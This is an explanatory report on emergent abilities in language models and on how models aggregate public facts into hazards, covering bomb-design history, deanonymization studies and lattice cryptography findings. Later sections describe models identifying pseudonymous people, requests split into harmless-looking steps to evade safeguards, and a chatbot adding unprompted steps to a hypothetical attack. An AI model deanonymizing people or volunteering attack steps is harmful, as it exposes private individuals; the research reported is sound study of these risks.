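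Other researchers have found sharp changes without using a pass mark. Gu and colleagues (also described by Berti and colleagues) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. Models below a certain size learned almost nothing from the biographies, while larger ones learned a great deal, and the change was visible in the loss. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports sharp changes within single training runs. The probability of the correct token rose sharply between one saved version of a model and the next, at a point that varied from run to run.

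However, Sun and Wang analysed thousands of models from a public leaderboard and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks, according to Berti and colleagues. But these models differ in their training data and methods, and if each family jumped at a different size, pooling them would produce a gradual curve.

An average can also hide changes in performance. Wu and Lo sorted MMLU questions by difficulty and found that as models grew, scores on the hard questions fell and then rose, while scores on the easy ones rose, dipped and rose again. For a while the two trends roughly cancelled out, so the average looked flat. A developer who had plotted the groups separately would have seen changes before the average moved.

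### Tasks that need enough layers

A network's design can also make an ability impossible below a certain size. In *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, Muşat (2024) studied chains such as "a = 3, b = a, c = b, what is c?", where the prompt contains every link and the model has to answer immediately. Muşat proved that, under two simplifying assumptions about attention, a model with fewer than log₃(2D) layers cannot follow a chain of D links.

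The assumptions are that a position in the text can take in information only from positions that already share some information with it, and that it then takes in all of their information. A position that has assembled one stretch of the chain can therefore add a neighbouring stretch on each side, so the amount of information it holds can at most triple with each layer. Five links need at least three layers, because log₃ 10 is about 2.1, and 14 links need at least four.

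The answer is a single token, and a model with too few layers can only guess it, so the choice of measure cannot create or remove this limit. Muşat calls this a very strong argument against the idea that emergent abilities are a mirage.

The proof shows that some abilities require a minimum depth, but this particular minimum is unlikely to explain the jumps of 2022. It grows so slowly with the length of the chain that a model with 32 layers, such as Llama 3 8B, could in principle follow about 900 trillion links. Practical limits are much tighter. Yao and colleagues found that the number of layers a small model needs grows in proportion to the number of hops. Muşat's own small models, with one to eight layers, all failed to learn chains of three links when training rewarded only the final answer, but they could learn chains when training also rewarded the intermediate items. Latent reasoning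 therefore requires enough layers, but having them doesn't guarantee it. A model that writes out its steps mostly avoids the limit.

### Are the abilities only learning from examples?

Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues questioned whether the tasks of 2022 had revealed new abilities. Most of the prompts contained solved examples, and larger models are better at working out a task from such examples, a skill called in-context learning. Perhaps this one general skill had improved, rather than many separate ones.

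Lu and colleagues tested four families of models on 22 tasks, with no examples in the prompt. According to Berti and colleagues, the models did little better than guessing on 20 of them. The two exceptions were a test of Hindu mythology, which requires memory, and a test of grammar in sentences with nonsense words, which requires knowledge of language. Lu and colleagues concluded that in-context learning, memory and linguistic knowledge account for the reported abilities.

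Berti and colleagues reply that the tested models are old and that newer ones do very well on mathematics, programming and science. This matters for judging current models, such as the Claude model that traced the elliptic-curve seeds without hints. But newer models have also had much more training in following instructions, so their success doesn't show what made the older ones improve.

A better objection is that in-context learning is itself an ability, and Lu and colleagues agree that it grows with scale. Their account simplifies the problem by reducing many surprising abilities to one, but it doesn't explain why that one appears when it does. For someone assessing danger, it makes little difference whether a model already has a skill or can learn it from three examples that a user supplies.

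### A stricter meaning

Krakauer and colleagues think that both sides look for emergence in the wrong place. In physics, they point out, a liquid counts as emergent because a few quantities, such as pressure and total mass, are enough to predict its flow, and nobody has to follow each molecule. An ability of a language model should likewise rest on a compact internal description, and they list five kinds of evidence for one, of which at least some should be present:

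- growth in size leads to a new internal organisation with a simpler description
- a rapid change, like freezing, leads to such an organisation
- the network compresses information and uses the compressed form
- it discovers a small set of building blocks from which it can represent much else
- it uses what it learned on one task to solve different ones

Krakauer and colleagues compare a jump in scores to a computer program that fails until someone adds the last missing piece. The program's performance jumps, but nothing has emerged. They also contrast trained networks with matter such as water, whose molecules are simple and alike, so any complex pattern they form is new. Training adjusts every weight of a language model to fit an immensely complex body of text, so a complex ability may just reflect the complexity of that text.

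Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that networks show genuine emergence. Each artificial neuron does simple arithmetic, but nobody can work out from this what the whole network will be able to do. An ability such as recognising cats belongs to the whole network, not to any single part. This is close to the oldest meaning of "emergence", which covers nearly everything a network learns.

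The stricter definition is also hard to apply, because researchers can seldom find the compact description it requires. Berti and colleagues, who favour the approach, say that most of the 137 abilities remain untested against it. They mention a promising case in which Yang and colleagues found parts of several models that turn words into abstract variables, much as algebra uses x and y, and then apply rules to the variables. Four versions of GPT-2, an older and smaller model, lacked these parts in any reliable form and did badly on the task. This ability could be emergent in both senses. But even a complete set of such findings would not measure danger, because a model that gives harmful help using many rules of thumb is no safer than one that uses a compact internal theory.

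### Facts and words

Wei and colleagues and Schaeffer and colleagues agree on much of the evidence. Both found that the loss can improve smoothly while exact-match scores jump, and neither group says that all jumps have the same cause. Much of their disagreement is about what "emergent" means. By Wei and colleagues' short definition from 2022, an ability that rises gradually from nothing to 90 percent is emergent. Schaeffer and colleagues use the word only for changes that are both sharp and unpredictable. Whether an ability counts as absent also depends on the test, since a model that is right once in 1,000 tries seems to lack the ability on a short test and to have it on a long one. No experiment can settle whether a jump in p¹⁰ is "real" when p rises smoothly, or whether an ability needs a compact mechanism to be called emergent.

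On some tasks, even a continuous score bends or jumps as models improve. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, likewise concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all. On multiple-choice tests, scores from small models have so far predicted the accuracy of large ones poorly. Researchers still disagree about which jumps in behaviour go with a reorganisation inside the network, and better tools for examining networks could settle that.

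### Why a smooth curve can still bring surprises

To get warning of an ability from a smooth curve, a developer must first think of the ability, write a test for it and choose a score that already improves in small models. Wei and colleagues observed that nobody knows the full range of tasks a model can perform from a prompt. Researchers plotted most of the smooth curves in this debate by going back to look for early signs of abilities they already knew had appeared.

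Methods for forecasting abilities have to account for how a small error about a single step can become a large error about a long task. Suppose a task has 50 steps, all of which must be right, and a developer predicts that the next model will get each step right 95 percent of the time. By the p^L formula, the model would complete the task 8 percent of the time. If it instead gets each step right 99 percent of the time, it completes the task 61 percent of the time. An error of four percentage points per step becomes an error of 53 points for the whole task.

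Repeated attempts can also make a weak ability useful. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries would look incapable on most tests, but someone who can make 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63 percent chance of at least one success. This matters most where a correct answer is quick to recognise, as with a password or a program that either runs or doesn't, and much less where each check takes weeks of laboratory work.

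Finally, the shape of a curve doesn't show how high it will go. An ability that improves by the same few points with every new model is easy to anticipate, but it can still become dangerous if nobody has decided in advance what level is too high. Benchmark scores alone aren't enough to set that level, because the harm depends on what people manage to do with the model's help.

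## Why an ability can appear suddenly during training

Some jumps remain when researchers use a continuous score, so something inside a model must occasionally change fast. Most of the evidence about what changes comes from following small models through training. A jump during training is different from an emergent ability in the 2022 sense, which is an ability that small models lack and larger ones have. But it can produce one if small models learn a skill later in training than large ones do, because a small model may then finish training before learning it.

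### The last missing skill

An ability that requires several skills does not appear until the model has learned the last of them. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) observed this in a small image generator. It drew circles or triangles that were red or blue and large or small. The training images covered only some of the eight combinations, and each image differed from a small blue triangle in at least two properties.

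By the fourth pass through the training data, the model drew roughly the right shapes and sizes, but until about the tenth pass it made nearly everything red, the most common colour. Around the twentieth pass it began to use blue in the easier new combinations, and around the fortieth it could draw small blue triangles. Three classifiers scored the images, one each for shape, size and colour. The average of the three scores rose fairly steadily, while their product rose sharply only late in training. For example, if shape and size each score 0.95 and colour scores 0.1, the average is 0.67 but the product is 0.09.

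Exact-match scoring uses the same arithmetic. Here, however, the factors are separate skills, and the jump came when the slowest of them caught up.

Okawa and colleagues describe the general case with a simple formula. Suppose a task needs n skills, and at each training step the model has a chance p of learning any skill it still lacks. The chance that it has all n after t steps is

P = (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ

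With p = 0.01, this gives:

| Skills needed | After 100 steps | 200 steps | 300 steps | 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 87% | 95% | 98% |
| 10 | 1% | 24% | 60% | 83% |

These figures are averages over many imagined runs. In any single run, the model lacks the ability until it learns the tenth skill, and has it fully from then on.

The waiting time grows slowly with the number of skills. One skill takes about 70 steps to reach an even chance, ten take 270, a hundred take 495 and a thousand take 725. A model that keeps picking up basic skills could therefore gain combinations of them very quickly. But the formula assumes that a model can combine any skills it has. The models Balesni and colleagues tested knew both halves of a two-hop question and still couldn't join them. Okawa and colleagues also warn against applying their results directly to large models, and even on photographs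 of faces, the expected order held only partly.

In ordinary language models, the parts of a combined ability usually appear before the whole. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed models with 410 million to 13 billion weights through training. They built tasks by chaining simpler ones, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form and then into capitals, so that "write" becomes "WRITING". In 54 of 76 cases, the chained task appeared no earlier than its parts. In 19 cases it appeared before one of them, and in three before both. The 54 cases slightly overstate how often the parts came first, because they include ties and the saved versions of each model were about 20 billion tokens apart.

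### Combinations that the training text never contained

Part of the pretraining loss is unavoidable, because people can continue a sentence in many ways. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) studies the rest, called the excess loss, which reflects what a model fails to understand. The paper's example is a sentence in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". A human reader knows that "they" means the councilmen. A model that assigns equal probability to the two groups has one bit of excess loss on that choice.

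Arora and Goyal imagine a large set of skills and a much larger set of short texts. Understanding each text takes k skills picked at random, such as resolving pronouns and knowing what permits are for. They also borrow a formula that other researchers had fitted to real models:

L = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and 1.61 is the unavoidable part of the loss. Making both N and D ten times larger cuts the loss above 1.61 roughly in half.

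To extend their theory from single skills to combinations, Arora and Goyal join texts in pairs. A model makes a mistake on a pair at most twice as often as on a single text. If each text uses k random skills, a pair uses 2k, which can be treated as k random pairs of skills. So if a model ten times larger makes half as many mistakes, it does as well on pairs of texts as the smaller model did on single texts, and whatever the theory guaranteed for single skills now holds for pairs of skills. Another tenfold increase extends the guarantee to sets of four skills, and a third extends it to sets of eight.

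Suppose there are 10,000 skills and a model trained on 10 billion tokens is good at each one. After three tenfold increases, to 10 trillion tokens, a model should be good at most sets of eight. There are about 10³² such sets and only 10¹³ tokens, so the training text can have contained only a tiny fraction of them.

This argument does not imply a sudden jump, and Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence". *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) does derive a sharp transition from a theory in which models build advanced skills out of basic ones instead of learning them directly from text. The two theories define emergence differently, so they don't strictly contradict each other.

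The weak point in Arora and Goyal's theory is its assumption that texts mix skills at random. Real texts group skills by subject, so two specialised skills from distant fields may almost never be needed together. The guarantee also covers only most combinations of skills, and only for text like the training text. The theory therefore makes it unsurprising that models can do things no document demonstrates, but a developer can't use it to determine whether a model has acquired one particular dangerous combination.

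### Many small jumps under a smooth curve

If models learn skills suddenly, one might expect the pretraining loss to fall in steps. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that it does, but that the steps are too small and too numerous to see. In their account, knowledge comes in indivisible pieces called quanta, and a network either has a given piece or lacks it. A piece might be a single fact or the ability to continue a numbered list. Networks learn the most frequently used pieces first, and the kth piece is useful with frequency

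pₖ ∝ k^−(α+1)

where α is a positive constant. A network with the first n pieces still makes errors wherever it needs a rarer one. Adding up the frequencies of all the missing pieces gives

L(n) − L(∞) ∝ n^−α

which is the kind of smooth curve that developers see. With α = 0.4, a network must learn nearly six times as many pieces to halve the remaining loss.

Michaud and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. In each subtask, the model had to determine whether the sum of three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones was odd or even. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks, while the overall loss fell smoothly. In a similar test with 64 subtasks, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026, *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*) found that the overall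 loss took about 23 times as long to drop as the loss on a typical subtask.

The pattern is less clear in real text. Michaud and colleagues examined Pythia, a family of open models with published versions saved throughout training. On some tokens the loss dropped at one particular model size, but on most it fell at several. Michaud and colleagues suggest that this is because most predictions draw on several pieces of knowledge. Their explanation is hard to refute, because any gradual curve can be explained by assuming enough pieces, and they concede that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) adds that the quantization model usually underestimates how fast the loss falls as training continues.

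Better evidence for hidden jumps comes from a method that doesn't require researchers to choose the skills in advance. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) grouped examples whose losses changed at the same moments. They also split the loss on each example by the direction in which the weights were moving. In a model learning to add three-digit numbers, grouping by the ordinary loss identified only the positions of the digits, while grouping by the split loss also revealed when the model learned to carry.

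The 2023 theory treats the pieces as independent, which can't be right for abilities that build on others. Minniti and colleagues changed the theory so that learning one piece can make another easier to learn. The network next learns the piece with the highest p/κ, where p is the share of examples that need the piece and κ is how hard it is to learn given what the network already has. For example, computing x⁸ directly is hard, but a network that can already square a number only has to square three times in succession.

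They also trained a network on tasks with two parts, where the answer is "no" only if both parts are "yes". On one such task, the loss fell to about half a bit when the network learned one part, levelled off, and fell again when it learned the other. Half a bit is the expected loss for a network that knows one part, because the answer is certain when that part is "no" and a coin toss when it is "yes". A half-learned ability can therefore show up in the loss on that task, even if the overall loss is too coarse to reveal it. But if the answer were "yes" only when exactly one part was "yes", knowing one part would not help, and the loss would stay flat until the network had learned both.

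### Learning where to look

Some jumps have a known cause inside the model. Each attention step runs several attention heads in parallel, and each head has an attention pattern that sets how much it draws on each earlier token. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) studied how grammatical attention patterns abruptly appear in BERT, an early language model from Google. Baherwani and colleagues tested whether new patterns cause new abilities.

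One study used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten random starts for each size. In one task, the prompt contained a sequence, such as the numbers 1 to 9, followed by the same sequence without its last item, and the model had to supply the missing item. Models of the same size learned this at very different points in training, and some of the smaller ones never did. All ten runs at 160 million weights succeeded, as did all ten at 410 million, and larger models learned the task earlier on average.

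In their main test, Baherwani and colleagues took the first saved version of a model that could do a task and the version just before it, which couldn't. They gave both the same prompt and replaced attention patterns in the earlier version with those from the later one, without changing any weights. Replacing the patterns of the 16 most influential heads gave the earlier version most of the missing ability, so it evidently already had most of the other components it needed. In the repetition task, one head had learned to attend to the previous token and another to find the item to copy, and the model needed both. They got similar results on three other tasks, including continuing a numbered list.

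This result is somewhat narrow, because Baherwani and colleagues picked the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt they used for the test, and each jump concerns a single prompt. When they tried several prompts for the repetition task, the model learned to complete them at different times. Its average score over many prompts would therefore rise more gradually.

To find out what makes a pattern hard to learn, researchers trained models on a puzzle in which each output digit depends on whether the sum of certain input digits is odd. This gives a model little to build on, since knowing two of three relevant digits reveals nothing about the answer. With 16 input digits, three of which mattered for each output, the loss stayed flat for long stretches and dropped whenever the model found another of the right sets. With 32 input digits, models almost always failed within 10,000 training steps,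 except when each output depended on a single digit or on all of them. The number of possible sets helps explain this, since there are 560 ways to choose 3 digits from 16 but about 600 million ways to choose 16 from 32.

When Baherwani and colleagues pushed the models' attention towards the right digits, the models learned the puzzle almost immediately, so most of the delay clearly came from finding the pattern. Giving a model more attention heads also helped, perhaps because each head searches separately. Larger language models usually have more heads, which may be one reason they learn such tasks earlier.

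### Same training, different outcomes

Researchers usually train one model of each size, so they can't separate the effect of size from luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small models from 200 random starts per size for addition and 250 for counting. The addition models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested on 40-digit ones. At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed.

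As the models grew, the share of successful runs and the average accuracy rose gradually, but the most common outcome switched abruptly from failure to success. A gradual change in the odds can therefore look like a jump to anyone who trains only one model of each size. For example, suppose the chance of success at five successive sizes is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent. A developer who trains one model at each size has a 57 percent chance of seeing every model fail up to some size and every larger one succeed, just as if there were a threshold.

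Zhao and colleagues found both kinds of curve in their data. On the counting task, one series of models improved suddenly and another improved almost in a straight line, although the two differed only in their random seeds. The clusters remained when the researchers used a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer, so scoring didn't create them.

The models did need a minimum size, but it was small. Highly successful addition runs first appeared at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer, well below the sizes at which most runs succeeded. Someone who trained one model per size would probably have overestimated the minimum. On the counting task, making models wider even lowered the success rate over some range of widths, though the successful runs kept improving. A larger model can therefore lack an ability that a smaller one has because of bad luck in training.

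Training a large model hundreds of times costs too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it with two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which have 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then continued training on a mixture of news and MMLU exam questions. They repeated this with up to 80 random resets per mixture.

When exam questions made up 5 percent of the training mixture, most copies of the smaller model scored near zero. With 10 percent exam questions, the copies split into two clusters, one scoring near zero and one scoring 25 percent or above. With more than 20 percent, the low cluster disappeared. The larger model didn't split at 10 percent. Guessing gives a score of 25 percent on these questions, so the split mainly reflects which copies had learned to answer in the required format and is weak evidence about knowledge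 or reasoning. The ordinary training loss of these copies formed a single smooth cluster, so loss curves couldn't distinguish the copies that had the ability from those that didn't.

Making models larger can also make them more consistent without making them right. Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions, where the correct rule depends on the structure of the sentence. "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" should become "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", but a model that moves the first auxiliary verb will start with "Doesn't". Models with three layers scored around 70 percent. Most models with six layers scored 100 percent, but a few scored zero because they consistently applied the wrong rule.

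### How far this applies to the largest models

These experiments show that a language model can gain an ability abruptly for reasons unrelated to how the ability is scored, and that chance affects when this happens. But the tasks were elementary, and the models trained repeatedly from different random starts had at most 1.5 billion weights. PaLM, a 2022 model, had about 360 times as many. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to larger models and more sophisticated abilities.

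Chance may matter less in large models. With 160 million weights, a model learned to complete a repeated string in all ten runs, and the larger Qwen model reliably learned the exam format from a mixture that taught it to the smaller one in only some runs. This suggests that larger models learn any given skill more reliably. But a harder skill could be as uncertain for a very large model as copying is for a tiny one. A developer would have to train the same very large model many times to check, which is far too expensive.

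It is also unclear whether an ability as complicated as working out a new result from published papers would appear suddenly. It might if the model lacked only one component and couldn't do the task without it. If many components each helped a little, the ability would probably improve gradually, as the loss on most tokens does in Pythia. Writing out its reasoning should also make the model less dependent on any single skill.

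One proposed way to get earlier warning is to look inside the model. Liu and colleagues used a model's accuracy on tasks with similar internal representations to estimate how its accuracy on a chained task changed during training. The estimates accounted for 68 to 84 percent of the variation on average, depending on the model. However, the method needs some examples that the model already answers correctly, as well as the other tasks' scores from the same point in training. It can therefore estimate how an existing ability developed, but it can't predict one that hasn't yet appeared.

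A developer who retrains a model with the same design and data can't assume that the old test results still apply. The new model may have an ability that the first one lacked, even if their losses are nearly identical, so each finished model needs its own tests.

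## How harmless public facts add up to a hazard

Thousands of Americans live in a typical zip code, and thousands share any given date of birth, but zip code, date of birth and sex together usually identify one person. The US has roughly 30,000 populated zip codes, and people under 80 have about 29,000 possible dates of birth. With two sexes, that makes about 1.7 billion combinations, or about five for every resident. In 2000 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that 87 percent of the US population had a unique combination.

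Aggregation means combining separately harmless pieces of information into something sensitive or dangerous. A reviewer who checks facts or documents one at a time will miss the harm, because it comes from the combination. Combining the pieces used to take a person's time and expertise, but language models can now do much of it.

### Four kinds of work

Someone who assembles a hazard from public sources has to find the facts, tell the right ones from the wrong ones, fit them together and notice what is missing. A traditional search engine mostly helps with the first step.

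| Work | Traditional search engine | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| finding the pieces | works well for a user who knows what to search for | can also choose the search terms, and recalls some pieces from training |
| telling right from wrong | ranks pages, which is a rough guide | can compare sources, but makes confident mistakes |
| fitting the pieces together | leaves this to the user | can write one connected answer |
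| noticing what is missing | leaves this to the user | can raise a point the user didn't ask about |

Wrong information can be a serious obstacle. People searching for the origin of the elliptic-curve seeds followed a mistaken story about a joke, while Claude set that story aside. But models also draw false conclusions from coincidences in their training data, and a user without expertise may not be able to tell that these conclusions are false.

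A search engine is least useful for finding what a user has overlooked, because the user has to know what to ask. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who has tested chatbots for dangerous output, told the New York Times that one of them added steps to a hypothetical attack without being prompted, according to the San Francisco news site SFist. "It was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it," he said. This is one expert's account, and it doesn't establish that the added steps would have worked.

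### Bomb designs from public sources

Governments worried about aggregation long before language models existed. In 1964 the Livermore laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons, asked two physicists with new doctorates to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources. A third joined in 1965. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country to build a bomb. The physicists finished their design after about three person-years of work, according to the National Security Archive (2025), which has published the declassified papers.

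The laboratory took care not to let the designers know whether they were on the right track. They could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, because a weapons expert's facial expression might have confirmed or ruled out an idea. When officials later declassified the reports, they withheld the list of publications the designers had used. Every item on it was public, but the list would save a reader much of the work of finding sources and judging which were useful.

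It is unclear how well the weapon would have worked. One of the designers recalled decades later that James Frank, a senior Livermore scientist, had estimated its force at the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb. The historian Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, found no evidence in the released report that the design was a success, and pointed to surviving passages in which Livermore's reviewers called the designers' confidence unwarranted. He thinks the hardest part is knowing that a design will work, which American and Soviet scientists learned from thousands of test explosions. Documents released since then weaken the doubt somewhat, because Frank told officials at the time of the experiment that it had succeeded, and the State Department called the design workable in a notice.

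In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate at Princeton, wrote a paper on how to design a crude bomb. He drew on declassified reports, basic physics and phone calls to companies. His adviser, the physicist Freeman Dyson, gave the paper an A and took it out of circulation. Dyson thought the design was too sketchy for anyone to say whether it would explode, but it frightened him that a 20-year-old had collected the information so quickly and easily.

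US secrecy rules account for this problem. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items. A NASA regulation reproduced in LegalFix's *§ 1203.302* restates the two conditions. The compilation must reveal an additional association or relationship that meets the standards for classification, and the individual items must not already reveal it. The order covers only information that the government owns or controls, so it doesn't stop a private person from compiling newspaper articles. The rules for nuclear weapons design are stricter. The Livermore physicists needed security clearances even to work from public sources, because the law treated whatever they designed as secret from the start.

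### The objection that it is all public already

AI companies often respond to worries about dangerous output by saying that the information is already public. After biosecurity experts told the New York Times about chatbots' detailed answers on pathogens, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic said that the answers reflected publicly available information and did not enable real-world harm, though they also acknowledged continuing risks, according to SFist. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* traces early scepticism about the danger to the same idea, that a model can't give an attacker anything a search engine couldn't.

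An answer can add something even if every fact in it is public, because someone has to put the facts together. For the Livermore design, that took three person-years of work by physicists whom Frank placed in the top quarter of their profession. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, told Transformer that typing a question and getting everything synthesised is starkly different from looking for the pieces oneself and probably failing.

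People will also combine public facts more often when doing so is cheaper. Suppose an investigator charges $50 an hour and needs four hours to identify one anonymous author. Identifying 10,000 authors would cost $2 million, which few people would spend without a strong reason. If a model can identify each author for $4, the total falls to $40,000.

The companies' defenders can accept all this and still reply that information is only one of several barriers. The Livermore report estimated that the plutonium plants would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, in 1960s dollars. Practical skill is another barrier. Frank thought even stolen blueprints would convey only some basic facts, and that understanding is much harder to pass on. Motive matters too. Transformer points out that the US awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year,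 yet biological attacks are extremely rare.

This is a good reply, but information still matters. Suppose an attacker has a 10 percent chance of getting the information right, a 20 percent chance of obtaining the materials and a 5 percent chance of having the practical skill. If these are independent, the attack succeeds 0.1 percent of the time. A model that raises the first chance to 50 percent raises the total to 0.5 percent, which is still low but five times as high. If the attacker cannot get the materials at all, better information makes no difference. For biology, only trials with people can show how much a model helps.

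Finding out who is behind a pseudonym takes no special materials or laboratory skill. Lack of information is almost the only obstacle, and researchers have measured how much language models reduce it.

### Inferring facts about a person

Suppose a Reddit user complains about always getting stuck waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 such a comment in *Beyond Memorization*, and it inferred that the user lived in Melbourne, where drivers are known for this manoeuvre. The comment named no city, so the model had to combine it with a fact from its training.

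Staab and colleagues tested how well nine models could guess personal attributes from 520 public Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments. The researchers first read the profiles and labelled up to eight attributes for each person: age, education, sex, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. GPT-4 did best, and its first guess was right for 85.5 percent of the 1,066 labels the researchers were fairly certain of. Its accuracy ranged from 98 percent for sex to 62.5 percent for income.

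Nobody checked the answers with the Reddit users, so these figures measure the model's agreement with careful human readers, who may have been wrong. Unlike the model, the readers could see which forum each comment came from and could use a search engine for the hardest cases. They took about 112 hours in total, or 13 minutes per profile. Staab and colleagues estimated that the model cost about a hundredth as much as a human and took 1/240 of the time.

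The researchers also used a commercial tool to delete names, places, organisations, dates, ages and numbers from the comments. GPT-4 still got the location right about 55 percent of the time, down from 86 percent, because dialect and local habits remained in the text. These results are now mainly of historical interest, since GPT-4 is an old model and couldn't search the web in these tests.

### Putting a name to a pseudonym

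Inferring someone's city falls far short of naming them. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could name them. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, so that they could check the model's answers. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave a model with web search a description of each user.

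The model correctly named 226 of them (67 percent). It named the wrong person 25 times and otherwise almost always declined to guess, so 90 percent of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, while a human investigator could have needed hours. But people who publish their names have little reason to hide other details, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these users were much easier to identify than most.

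Lermen and colleagues also tried the model on interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had partly redacted before publishing. The model proposed names for 11 of 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. The researchers judged nine of the names correct, but they had no way to be sure.

A larger experiment measured the contributions of searching and judging separately. The task was to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. The table shows how many of the 987 profiles each approach matched correctly when the researchers made it cautious enough that 90 or 99 percent of its matches were right.

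| Approach | Matched, with 90% of matches right | Matched, with 99% of matches right |
|---|---|---|
| older statistical method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| search for similar profiles | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| the same search, with models judging the candidates | 54.2% | 45.1% |

When nearly every match had to be right, having a language model judge the candidates raised the success rate tenfold. Language models contributed even more than this figure suggests, because the similarity search also used one to represent the profiles. The "already public" argument doesn't account for this difference. Every profile was public under all three approaches, but the success rate ranged from almost nothing to nearly half.

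All 987 people had an account to find. In practice, many pseudonymous users have no matching profile, and an attacker may link them to strangers. Lermen and colleagues calculate the share of matches that are right as

precision = πT / (πT + πF + (1 − π)G)

Here π is the share of users who have a match. Of those users, the attacker matches a share T correctly and a share F to the wrong person. G is the share of users without a match whom the attacker links to someone. Suppose T is 50 percent and F and G are 1 percent each. If every user has a match, 98 percent of the attacker's matches are right. If only one user in 100 has a match, a third of the attacker's matches are right.

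An attacker can reduce false matches by guessing less often. In a test on Reddit users, Lermen and colleagues estimated that one version of their attack could still identify about 9 percent of the users who had a match, with 90 percent precision, even if only one user in 10,000 had one. The evidence for this estimate is thin. They tested about 5,000 users without a match, and a single false match among them would have meant a false-match rate of 0.02 percent, far too high for 90 percent precision. The estimate must therefore come from a setting that produced no false matches in the sample. But if the true rate were 0.02 percent, a sample of that size would still contain no false matches more than a third of the time, and only about 4 percent of the attacker's matches would be right. The attack clearly works on people who are likely to have a match, but it is much less certain how well it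 would work on a random pseudonym.

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) measured how much web search helps language models identify people. They tested 15 setups of various models on 822 artificial interviews, each based on public information about a real person. The best five named about 48 percent of the people correctly. Three models still named between 15 and 28 percent without search, using only what they had learned in training. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, made confident identifications in 39 percent of the interviews with search and 12 percent without it, but with about the same accuracy.

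When the right person appeared in the search results, the model identified them more than 88 percent of the time. The main difficulty in this experiment was finding the person, whereas in the LinkedIn experiment it was judging the candidates. The scope of the searches is enough to explain this difference, since this experiment covered the whole web and the LinkedIn one used a fixed list that always included the right account.

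The rate was far lower for real interviews. Wen and Li examined all 1,250 interviews in Anthropic's collection and could verify matches for only 43, or 3.4 percent. Some correct identifications may have been impossible to verify, but many people probably say too little about themselves to be identified.

It is difficult to stop models from identifying people. When Wen and Li instructed models to respect privacy, accuracy fell from 75 to 22 percent on a sample of interviews that models had been able to identify. However, in 37 percent of the answers that withheld a name, the model had already retrieved it during its search. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), another study of identification by models, found that safeguards can also make models worse at legitimate tasks. Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI companies can reliably block such attacks, because each request looks like ordinary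 summarising, searching or ranking, even though the requests together can identify someone.

### Weaknesses that no document describes

The names in these experiments were all on the web already. But in cryptography, models have found weaknesses that nobody had published. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks from July, neither of which affected systems in use. One was a strong attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other was a new attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher.

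On November 30 Anthropic published four papers with results on lattice cryptography that an internal Claude model had found. A lattice is a grid of points in many dimensions, and some lattice problems appear to be hard even for quantum computers. The US standards agency NIST therefore based two of its post-quantum standards on lattices, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. Both use structured lattices, whose extra algebraic regularity makes them more efficient. One of the papers describes a quantum algorithm that exploits this regularity.

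A panel of 21 independent cryptographers assessed the attack. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives its running time as

n^O(log n)

where n is the size of each structured component and the number of components is fixed. To see what this means, ignore the constants and take n^(log₂ n), which equals 2^((log₂ n)²). Doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the exponent from 64 to 81. For an attack that takes 2ⁿ steps, the exponent would double. Making the components larger therefore adds much less security against a quantum computer than cryptographers had believed.

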